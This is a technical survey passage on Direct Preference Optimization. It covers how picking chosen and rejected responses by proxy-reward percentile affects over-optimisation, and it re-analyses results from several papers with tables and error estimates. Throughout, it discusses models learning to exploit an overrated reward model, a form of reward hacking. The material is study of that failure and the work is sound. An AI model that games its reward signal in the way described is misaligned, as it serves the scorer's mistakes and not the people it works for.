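### A ceiling in the data is not a ceiling on the model

Suppose a developer worried about overrated responses takes chosen responses from between the 60th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward, and rejected ones from below the 30th. The data then contains no responses from above the 80th percentile, so one might expect the trained model to avoid such responses too.

The DPO loss gives it no reason to do so, because the loss contains only the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, and half of what the reference model writes is neither. For that half, p_w/p_l in the formula of Pan and colleagues is zero divided by zero. All three trained models in the following table have the same loss, 0.007 at β = 0.1, if probabilities keep their original proportions within the chosen range and within the rejected range.

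| Model | Below 30th | 30th to 60th | 60th to 80th (chosen) | Above 80th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Drops only the rejected range | ~0% | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Writes only from the chosen range | ~0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Moves above the ceiling | ~0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

In the last model, the chosen responses have lost 95% of their probability. The loss doesn't reflect this because the rejected responses have lost far more. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this weakness "likelihood underdetermination". Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both responses leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient also fades once the margin is large, so nothing pushes the chosen response's probability back up.

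How the network generalises determines which of these models training produces. A network uses the same parameters for every response. If responses at the 70th percentile are more detailed and confident than those at the 15th, training strengthens whatever produces detail and confidence, and responses at the 95th percentile may have more of both.

Suppose the implicit reward rises linearly with quantile, again with β = 0.1. By the time the average margin reaches 0.2, 53% of the model's responses come from above the 80th percentile, though the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to about 0.60. At an average margin of 1, 97% come from above the 80th percentile and 17% from above the 99th. The implicit reward won't be linear in real networks, but the example shows how little training it can take for a model to exceed a ceiling that every pair in the data stays within.

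A theorem by Pan and colleagues appears to rule this out. Under the theorem, a DPO training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the distribution behind the pairs never produces that response. The proof assumes that each step adjusts every response's log-ratio separately, as if the model stored one number per response, and it ignores second-order terms in the step size. The first assumption fails for a language model because it shares its parameters across all responses. Even for a model that does store one number per response, the theorem can't hold exactly, because probabilities must sum to one. When the rejected range falls from 30% to nearly nothing, that probability has to go to other responses. Such a model does preserve the proportions among unseen responses, as in the second row of the table.

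The benchmark results in the same paper also count against a literal reading. One of the paper's DPO runs raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%. This rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's, after correcting for length. A model's exact answers to benchmark questions rarely appear in its training pairs, so the score would have barely moved if unseen responses had kept their probabilities. DPO is useful because it generalises to unseen responses, but this can also take the model past a ceiling.

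The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, reported only early signs that DPO does about as well as reinforcement learning on responses unlike its training data, and left the question open. Later theory is less encouraging. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), guarantees for standard DPO require the data to cover the responses of every model that training might produce, though some modified losses need coverage of only one good model. A dataset with a ceiling deliberately leaves out the responses that a model above the ceiling would write, so it does not meet the requirement for standard DPO.

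A developer can encode the ceiling in the data by including responses above it as rejected examples. If the developer draws chosen responses evenly from the band between the 90th and 98th percentiles, and rejected ones at random from the whole range, the ratio p_w/p_l is 12.5 inside the band and zero outside. Raising this ratio to any positive power leaves it constant inside the band and zero outside, so for every β the target is the reference model limited to the band. The target therefore does not overshoot, and it gives the same protection as picking from the band directly.

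Two practical problems remain. First, only 2% of the rejected responses lie above the ceiling, while 90% lie below the band, so a network may learn the simple rule that higher-scoring responses are better and treat the exceptions as noise. Second, the rejected response has the higher proxy reward in those exceptional pairs, and nearly all pipelines keep only pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. This filter deletes the pairs that enforce the ceiling.

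### Decline within a single pass

The main experiment on DPO's own over-optimisation dates from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Rafailov and colleagues, in their work on direct alignment algorithms, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The data were about 92,000 pairs of summaries with human preferences. They compared three losses at seven values of β each:

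| Loss | Formula, with m the margin | What happens at a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | keeps falling towards zero |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | rises again once m exceeds 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | stays at zero once m exceeds 1 |

Each run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the model's win rate served as the gold reward.

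For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, described these curves well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and its win rate began to fall almost at once, while the win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly fell.

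Runs with small β typically reached their peak win rate early in a single pass over the data, and their KL divergence kept rising afterwards. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 training steps at the batch size used. The learning rate took 150 steps to reach its full value, so these models peaked soon after that. The timing is approximate because each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, and a win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

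IPO's squared loss gives the margin a finite target, and IPO was less prone to decline, which fits the argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. But SLiC also stops rewarding larger margins, and it behaved much like DPO, so DPO's lack of a finite target can't be the whole explanation. None of the three losses constrains unseen responses, and this may be the more important cause.

A toy experiment in the same paper supports that reading. The researchers built a small tree of choices in which they could compute the probability of every sequence. They first trained a recurrent network on three example sequences, then on a single preference between two of them. Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, and the chosen sequence often became less likely along with the rejected one. Repeated DPO runs with identical settings gave noticeably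 different results, as expected when the loss doesn't determine the outcome. One pair is an extreme case, but language models are also trained on only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the training loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. A developer who wants to stop at the peak therefore needs some form of gold reward during training, as does one who has set a ceiling on the data and wants to know whether the model has passed it.

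Because no reward model selected these pairs, the experiment doesn't measure how much score-based selection adds to the decline.

### Longer answers

A model's departure from its training data is easiest to see in the length of its responses. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarisation tasks. For each prompt they sampled eight responses, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a pair. They ran DPO and IPO with several values of β on these pairs and on the original datasets.

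When DPO or IPO matched the win rate of the method that Gui and colleagues propose, the average response became nearly twice as long. Returning the best of eight samples, chosen by the same reward model, gave a high win rate with little change in length. Most of the growth therefore came from training on the pairs, rather than from any bias the reward model had towards long answers. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect the increase in length, so it is a poor way to detect this kind of drift.

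Gui and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to the DPO loss, which allows the model to lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and in their experiments it tended to go to very long ones. Wills and colleagues note more generally that a model can rank every pair correctly relative to its reference while both responses in each pair become less likely.

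In their summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of new responses. Length was a better predictor for small models than for large ones, and under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. They also added a length penalty to the loss, which changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the decline in win rate remained and may have become worse.

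The method of Gui and colleagues, BoNBoN, attacks the overshoot directly by giving the model a finite target. They work out how a model that exactly reproduced best-of-n would treat the best and worst responses of a pool. Compared with the reference model, the log of the probability ratio between the two would rise on average by

(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is about 18.15. One part of the BoNBoN loss is the squared distance from this number, so overshooting the target raises the loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount. Ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 reaches the same point when the margin is about 1.8 and the loss about 0.15, and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

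If the loss only set a target for the ratio, both probabilities could still fall. The second part of the loss therefore trains the model to reproduce the best response, as in ordinary supervised learning. Both parts have the same ideal solution, the best-of-n distribution. Gui and colleagues favour this solution because it wins against the reference model with probability n/(n + 1), which is within one percentage point of the highest win rate any model could achieve at the same KL divergence.

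In tests, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85% on dialogue with little change in response length, close to the theoretical 89% for the best of eight. But the reward model that picked the pairs also judged the results, so the proxy and gold rewards were the same. The experiment shows that a developer can keep a model close to the selection rule used to make its data. It did not test whether best-of-eight was a safe rule to imitate, and a model that copies best-of-n faithfully also copies the exploits that best-of-n would select.

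### Repeated rounds of selection

Many developers run preference training in rounds. They sample new responses from the trained model, score them, build new pairs and train again. This partly solves the coverage problem, because responses missing from the first round appear in the second, where the scorer can give bad ones low scores. But if the scorer overrates them, each round selects for the same error.

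The quantile formula shows roughly how fast this happens. With best-of-five chosen responses, random rejected ones and β = 0.1, the first round's target is the best of 41 original samples. If training reaches that target and the second round starts from the new model, the second target is the best of 41 × 41, or 1,681, original samples. After three rounds it is the best of about 69,000, with a KL divergence of about 10. That pool is slightly larger than the largest on which Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n. Keeping the original model as the reference in the second round hardly helps. The target is still the best of 1,641, because the new pairs come from a model that has already moved away from the original, and the formula applies the full exponent to them.

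Real training stops well short of these ideal targets, so the numbers indicate the direction of change but not its size. The calculation also assumes that the developer selects the chosen responses afresh from each new model. Pan and colleagues analyse the case where the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current model. For small β, the gradient is then approximately that of supervised training on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. If the model drifts towards a new kind of response, such responses start to appear among the rejected ones, and training makes them less likely again.

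The overshoot disappears in this arrangement. Putting the current model in place of p_l in the formula and solving for the point where training comes to rest gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)) · p_w(y)^(1/(1+β))

For best-of-five chosen responses and β = 0.1, the model's median is at the 86th percentile, just below the chosen data's median and far below the 98.3rd percentile. Fixed chosen responses can therefore impose a ceiling on the model, provided that the rejected responses are always sampled from the current model as it changes.

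Pan and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model. On one dataset, DPO with fixed chosen responses reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for plain supervised training on the same responses. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. These small differences fit the theory. In a separate experiment, mixing in 10% of pairs with rejected responses from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Mixing in 20% did no better than 10%. The experiments measured benchmark performance without tracking separate proxy and gold rewards, so the gains don't establish that mixing in these pairs reduces over-optimisation.

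Limits set by percentile shift in later rounds because the percentiles refer to the current model. If training exactly reaches the target for the 90th-to-98th-percentile band, with random rejected responses, the second round's band lies between the 97.2nd and 97.8th percentiles of the original model, still below the first ceiling. But if the first round overshoots to the equivalent of best-of-41, the new model's 98th percentile is the original model's 99.95th, and the same limit now admits most of the responses that the developer meant to exclude.

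## Picking both responses by their place in the score distribution

Testing floors and ceilings directly requires training separate models on datasets that differ only in where the chosen and rejected responses fall among the pool's scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this, with 84 models trained using DPO. Its results support a floor much more clearly than a ceiling.

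The researchers started from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained two of them, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, to follow instructions. The developers of the other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, had already tuned them as assistants. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and an open reward model called ArmoRM supplied the proxy rewards. Each DPO run made one pass through its data.

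For each prompt, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses from the model and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of their scores. They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. Any two of these make a pair, with the higher-scored response as the chosen one, so there are 21 possible pairings and 21 datasets for each of the four models. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions.

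### Larger pools without better models

Xiao and colleagues first tested the usual pairing of the highest- and lowest-scored responses, here called max–min. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Model | Before DPO | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 | 43.1 |
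| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 33.5 |

Five samples worked far better than two, but going from 5 to 200 made almost no difference overall. On this measure, only Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse, while two models stayed level and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved, although Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a decline. Even a level result is disappointing, because the developer generates forty times as many samples and the chosen responses score much higher.

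The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct cover more pool sizes. Its win rate was 45.2% at n = 5, 46.9% at 20, 43.0% at 60, 43.1% at 200 and 42.0% at 400. Training loss, however, was lower with larger pools.

With 805 questions, a win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The true standard error of the difference is somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, but it leaves out chance differences between training runs, and Xiao and colleagues give only one result per dataset. The drop of 3.2 points between n = 5 and n = 400 is therefore not much larger than one standard error. Stronger evidence of a decline is that all three pools of 60 or more did worse than both smaller ones. The win rate without length correction also fell, from 47.9% at n = 5 to 42.0% at n = 400.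 The decline in this model is probably real, but not large.

### A floor helps and a ceiling mostly does not

Max–min uses an extreme response on both sides of the pair, so its failure doesn't reveal which side is at fault. Xiao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, and four of those runs separate the two limits:

| | Rejected: minimum | Rejected: mean − 2 SD |
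|---|---|---|
| Chosen: maximum | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Chosen: mean + 2 SD | 39.4 | 50.7 |

Adding a floor to max–min raised the win rate by 7.1 points, nearly three standard errors. Adding a ceiling as well gave the best result in the table, but the further gain was only 1.6 points, well within the noise. A ceiling without a floor lowered the win rate by 2.7 points, which may also be due to chance.

Comparing results with 200 and 400 samples gives a second estimate of the noise. A response two SDs above the mean is about equally good in either pool, so pairings that avoid both extremes should produce nearly the same model. Xiao and colleagues ran four such pairings at both sizes, and the results differed by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Among these, the pairing with both a floor and a ceiling scored 48.2% with 200 samples and 50.7% with 400. With 200 samples, it beat the pairing with only a floor by less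 than 0.1 points.

All four models can be compared at 200 samples. The table shows how many points each limit added or took away.

| Model | Floor added to max–min | Ceiling added to max–min | Ceiling added to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +2.3 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.7 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.7 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
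| Average | +2.9 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

The averages have a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, so the floor's benefit is clear but the ceiling's effect can't be distinguished from zero. The paper recommends the pairing with both limits as the best in most cases. It was the best of the 21 pairings for both Llama models, though only narrowly for one of them, but choosing the maximum was better for both Mistral models.

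The same pattern holds in the rest of the grid. Across five different chosen responses in each of four models, replacing the minimum with the response at −2 SD raised the win rate in 18 of 20 cases. In both exceptions, the chosen response came from below the mean. Replacing the maximum with the response at +2 SD raised the win rate in six of 20 cases, never by more than 0.8 points.

Length correction does not explain this pattern. In the uncorrected win rates, the floor added between 2.7 and 5.7 points to max–min for the three models with usable figures, and adding a ceiling to it changed the result by between −1.0 and +0.8. (The paper's chart of uncorrected win rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct repeats the numbers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, apparently by mistake.)

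### How high the ceiling was

If scores are normally distributed, a ceiling at +2 SD lies at about the 98th percentile. The response closest to it is usually the fourth- or fifth-highest in a pool of 200, and roughly the ninth-highest in a pool of 400. The experiment therefore compared the highest-scoring response with others near the top, so its result doesn't support choosing responses with middling scores.

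The grid also includes chosen responses from further down. These are the win rates when the rejected response is at −2 SD:

| Model | Chosen: mean | +1 SD | +2 SD | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.3 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.5 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 34.2 |

Lowering the ceiling from +2 SD to +1 SD (about the 84th percentile) lowered performance by 1.8 to 3.2 points in every model. Choosing responses at the mean lowered it by 5 to 9 points.

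Some of this loss could come from the smaller gap, since moving the chosen response down brings it closer to the rejected one. Pairs with equal gaps allow a fairer comparison. Pairing a chosen response at +1 SD with a rejected one at −2 SD gives a gap of 3 SDs, as does pairing +2 SD with −1 SD. The second pairing did better in all four models, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, so the chosen response's own score seems to matter, not just its distance from the rejected one.

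These results also suggest that ArmoRM does not have a flaw like the one in the earlier example, where bad responses fill the top 1% of the scores. In that example, the best of 200 responses is usually a bad one, while the fifth-best rarely is. With such a flaw, the models trained on the maximum would have done far worse than those trained on +2 SD, but the two groups did about equally well.

A more direct test uses DPO to train the model to prefer the maximum-scored response to the one at +2 SD. If the top-scored responses were usually worse, the win rate should have dropped below its starting point. It rose in all four models, though only by 1.1 to 3.1 points. Training the model to prefer +2 SD to +1 SD, where the score gap is slightly larger, raised it by 4.3 to 10.9 points. ArmoRM's scores seem to become less informative near the top of the range, but not misleading.

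That conclusion depends on the AlpacaEval judge. If the judge overrates the same responses as ArmoRM, a model could learn their shared mistakes and still score well. The conclusion also applies only to a reward model good enough to be useful on these prompts. Xiao and colleagues say their method assumes a strong reward model, but a ceiling helps most when the reward model is weak.

They also tried positions three and four SDs from the mean, found no benefit, and concluded that two SDs were enough. The test could hardly have shown a difference, because most pools contain no responses that far out. The highest of 200 normally distributed scores averages about 2.75 SDs above the mean. In about three quarters of such pools no response reaches +3 SD, and in more than 99% none reaches +4 SD. The response closest to either position is then the maximum, so the datasets contained mostly the same pairs.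 With −2 SD as the rejected position, the win rates were 48.1% for the maximum, 48.3% for +3 SD and 48.1% for +4 SD. The same holds at the bottom, where the win rates were 43.1% for the minimum, 43.6% for −4 SD and 44.1% for −3 SD.

### Why the lowest-scored response does harm

Xiao and colleagues explain the failure of max–min by saturation. Write s for the standard deviation of the scores. For large n, the expected maximum is roughly s√(2 log n) above the mean and the expected minimum equally far below it, so the gap is about

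2s√(2 log n)

They put this gap into the logistic term of the DPO loss, log σ(gap), which flattens out near zero as n grows. They argue that the useful learning signal then fades and the model overfits to outliers.

This argument is mistaken because the gap above is a difference in reward-model scores, while the DPO loss contains only implicit rewards. A pair with a large score gap therefore starts training with the same loss and gradient weight as any other pair.

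Even if the scores did enter the loss, ArmoRM's would be too close together to cause saturation at any practical pool size, yet the decline occurred with ArmoRM. Xiao and colleagues plot the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts. ArmoRM's scores have standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.010, so the best and worst of 400 would differ by at most about 0.06. The logistic function is 0.51 at that gap, barely above its value of 0.5 at zero. Skywork, a second reward model in the paper, has standard deviations of 3.7 and 5.4. On that scale, even the best and worst of five would typically be more than 8 points apart, and the function would already be above 0.999.

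The training loss shows how much DPO actually saturates. A pair with loss L has a gradient weight of 1 − e^(−L), which is 0.5 at the start of training. On max–min data, the loss fell to roughly 0.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives a weight of about 0.26, and to around 0.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gives a weight of about 0.10. Saturation was therefore stronger in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model that max–min harmed least.

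A comparison within the grid also counts against any explanation based on the gap alone. If scores are normal, the maximum paired with −2 SD has the same average gap as +2 SD paired with the minimum, about 4.75 SDs. The first pairing has a floor and the second has a ceiling:

| Model | Maximum against −2 SD | +2 SD against minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.1 | 14.8 | 4.3 |
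| Mistral-7B | 19.6 | 15.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 42.6 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.2 | 30.9 | 3.3 |

Equal gaps produced clearly different models, so something about the minimum itself must cause the problem. However, the second gap is somewhat larger if the scores have a long lower tail, and Xiao and colleagues mention that real scores are often skewed. Separately, very small gaps also worked poorly, with +2 SD against +1 SD reaching only 34.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that researchers disagree on whether wide or narrow gaps are better for DPO.

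Xiao and colleagues also suggest overfitting, because max–min data gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. However, each run made a single pass over the data, so the loss at each step was measured on pairs the model had not yet trained on, and ordinary overfitting can't explain why it was low. The low loss means the model had learned to tell maximum from minimum responses in new pairs, but this task was easy and what the model learned from it was of limited use.

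A more plausible explanation is that the lowest-scored response in a large pool is an unusual kind of failure. The model produces such a response about once in 200 attempts, and it may be cut short, off-topic or a needless refusal. DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, as Pan and colleagues' formula describes. If nearly all the rejected responses are rare failures, the model can lower its loss by avoiding them, and it learns little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. A response at −2 SD is still poor but may be closer to the model's usual mistakes. This would explain the low loss, the benefit of a floor and the difference between pairings with equal gaps. The explanation remains a guess because Xiao and colleagues did not examine the text of the lowest-scored responses.

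The value of β may also matter. Three of the four models trained at β = 0.01, lower than the values Pan and colleagues describe as common. At that setting, a margin of 1 between the implicit rewards means the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which trained at β = 0.1, was the only model that clearly gained from larger max–min pools, and it gained least from a floor. The larger β may have kept it from moving too far on easy pairs. But with only one model at that setting, the effect of β can't be separated from other differences between the models. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct at both values would test this and take little compute.

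### The missing reward curves

A win rate that falls as n grows resembles the over-optimisation curve of Gao and colleagues, with pool size in place of KL divergence. The AlpacaEval judge could serve as the gold reward, and ArmoRM's average score for each trained model's answers would be the proxy reward. But Xiao and colleagues did not report that score, so it is unclear whether it kept rising as the win rate fell.

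That number would distinguish two failures. If the model trained on the best and worst of 400 had higher ArmoRM scores but a lower win rate than the one trained on five, it would have learned to exploit ArmoRM. If its ArmoRM scores were lower too, it would have learned less from its data. The weak effect of the ceiling and the strong effect of the floor fit the second explanation better, because a model should learn to exploit ArmoRM mainly from chosen responses that ArmoRM overrates.

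The paper reports one set of proxy scores. For 1,000 prompts, the average score of the three highest-scoring responses rises as the pool grows from 10 to 400 responses, under both ArmoRM and Skywork. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the best responses improve in quality, but the top scores rise with pool size however bad the reward model is, so the increase isn't evidence of better quality. They also evaluated each model only at the end of training and did not report KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the max–min models were better earlier in training.

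### Best of n against worst of five

Xiao and colleagues used these results to derive a rule that needs no estimate of the mean or standard deviation. The developer samples n responses, then uses the highest-scored of all n as the chosen response and the lowest-scored of five random ones as the rejected response. At n = 5 this is ordinary max–min selection. As n grows, the chosen response becomes more extreme, while the rejected one's score stays about the same on average.

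The paper describes the lowest-scoring of five responses as a good approximation of one 2 SD below the mean, but the minimum of five normal draws averages only 1.16 SD below the mean and falls more than 2 SD below it in just 11% of cases. The mistake may have come from the formula √(2 log n), which gives 1.79 for n = 5 but is accurate only for very large n.

The rule can work anyway, because the choice of −2 SD matters less than the paper suggests. With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% with the rejected response at −2 SD, 47.8% at −1 SD and 47.7% at the mean. The two Mistral models were more sensitive and lost 2.3 and 2.5 points when the rejected response moved from −2 SD to −1 SD. Developers therefore have some freedom in where they place a floor, but how much depends on the model.

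Under the new rule, win rates rose for all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. This is further evidence against a ceiling at these pool sizes, since the only change was that the chosen responses scored higher. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school science questions and grade-school mathematics did not fall. Its mathematics score was 75.1% before DPO and between 75.2% and 77.3% afterwards, with no clear trend in n. These tests would reveal serious damage to the model's abilities but probably not a tendency to give padded or flattering answers.

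The gains are small for the amount of sampling. Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples, against 45.2% for their own max–min run with five. SimPO's developers had earlier published results for the same model, also with five samples, of 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Changing the loss may therefore have helped more than using 80 times as many samples, although the two groups' training set-ups differed. Both the 49.1% and the uncorrected win rate of 50.2% match the earlier result for the maximum against −2 SD, so the comparison probably used that pairing and not the worst of five.

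Xiao and colleagues tested the rule again with Skywork scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to check that it did not depend on ArmoRM. The win rate again rose with n and then levelled off. This supports the rule's main claim, that larger pools do no harm if only the chosen response becomes more extreme. They did not publish max–min results for large pools scored by Skywork, so the evidence for the decline under max–min selection comes from only one reward model.

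Most developers may never see this decline. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes max–min selection from four responses, and *BEACON* (2025) samples between 3 and 16 per prompt before taking the best and worst. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of four responses averages −1.03 SD and the worst of 16 averages −1.77 SD. Both are above the −2 SD floor that helped in these experiments, so adding that floor would rarely change which response such a pipeline rejects.

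## How good the chosen response needs to be

A ceiling prevents the developer from using the response that the scorer rates highest. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a ceiling at the 98th percentile hardly lowered the win rate, while lower ceilings reduced it by several points. Other researchers have varied the quality of chosen responses more widely, and some have trained on chosen responses worse than the model's own.

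### Better chosen responses, same rejected ones

Pan and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They took 4,603 prompts from the public dataset Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had five responses, some from the datasets and some from Mistral models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model sorted these responses into tiers from best to worst. One set of DPO runs varied the chosen response and always used the worst response as the rejected one, while the other varied the rejected response and always used the best as the chosen one. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The rate before DPO was 12.7%.

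| Tier of the varied response | Chosen varied, Open Assistant 2 | Chosen varied, UltraFeedback | Rejected varied, Open Assistant 2 | Rejected varied, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | – | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Low | 15.2 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 17.0 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| High | 17.4 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best | 20.9 | 36.5 | – | – |

The chosen response mattered much more than the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, moving the chosen response from low to best raised its average Skywork score by about 4 points and the win rate by 10.7 points. Moving the rejected response from high to worst changed its score by about 5.3 points but the win rate by only 2.9 points. Per point of score, the chosen response affected the win rate about five times as much as the rejected response on UltraFeedback, and three to four times as much on Open Assistant 2.

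Using the best response rather than the second-best as the chosen response added 5.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.5 on Open Assistant 2. A selection rule that excluded the top-scored response would have lost that gain.

The Skywork model picked the responses and a different model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so the two measures are separate, although the models may favour some of the same qualities. Pan and colleagues also ran four benchmarks that don't depend on a model's judgement: general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). Only the AlpacaEval win rate rose with every improvement in the chosen response on both datasets, although they describe every benchmark as climbing with its quality. On Open Assistant 2, every DPO run lowered the IFEval score. But among the runs that rejected the worst response, choosing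 the best response gave the highest score on all four benchmarks with both datasets, which preferences shared by the two models can't explain.

The experiment provides less evidence about extreme scores, because "best" here means the top of five responses. A flaw confined to the top 1% of scores, as in the earlier example, would hardly have shown up. The responses also came from several models, so moving up a tier may have changed which model wrote the chosen response as well as the quality of that response.

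Raising the chosen response while the rejected one stays put also widens the gap. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues built four more datasets from UltraFeedback:

| Chosen responses | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Better, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 |
| Worse, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 |
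| Better, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| Worse, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 |

When the gap between chosen and rejected responses was nearly equal, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. Pan and colleagues also kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap this way added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

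All of this depends on which model scores the responses. Pan and colleagues mention 10,000 prompts on which their reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently. Training on the reward model's picks produced a better model than training on the judge's. This result supports using their reward model, but it doesn't show how a weak one would have done.

### Two rounds of picking the best

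Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for reward hacking directly, using the same starting model and UltraFeedback. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses, scored them and the original chosen response with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and made the highest-scored of the 17 the new chosen response. After training on these pairs, they repeated the process, sampling from the newly trained model and training it further.

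Proxy reward rose after each round. Kim and colleagues compared models by taking the highest-scored of eight responses from each. By this measure the two-round model beat one trained on the original pairs on 58.6% of prompts. The same reward model had picked the training data, so this win rate can't reveal over-optimisation. For that they turned to benchmarks, given here in per cent:

| Training | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
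|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 64.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| One round of selection | 62.9 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| Two rounds of selection | 61.6 | 57.1 | 77.0 | 68.6 |

Kim and colleagues read the second round generously when they conclude that there is no consistent evidence of reward hacking and that performance stayed largely stable. In that round, IFEval fell by about 7.5 points, nearly three standard errors on a test of some 540 prompts, and GSM8K fell by almost 4 points. MMLU fell in both rounds. Proxy reward rose while most of the independent measures fell, which is roughly the pattern expected from over-optimisation.

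It may still have another cause. Each round made three passes over the data, so the two-round model had trained for twice as long as the others, and ordinary overfitting could have contributed. Kim and colleagues trained the right control, a model given two rounds on the original pairs, but they report only how it compares on proxy reward. A model can also lose accuracy on such tests without learning to exploit its scorer. The results give little reason for a ceiling in the first round, when only TruthfulQA fell by more than about a point. The second round is more worrying, as the earlier calculation about repeated selection suggests it should be.

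Their theory favours selecting the best response, but it assumes the reward is exactly right, so choosing from more responses can never select an overrated one. They study a simple model that answers each input with a number, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the right answer. Picking the best of K answers strengthens the training signal most when the model is far from the target. Near the target, the curvature of the loss, one of their two measures of that signal, is lower than with ordinary sampling.

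### Softer selection

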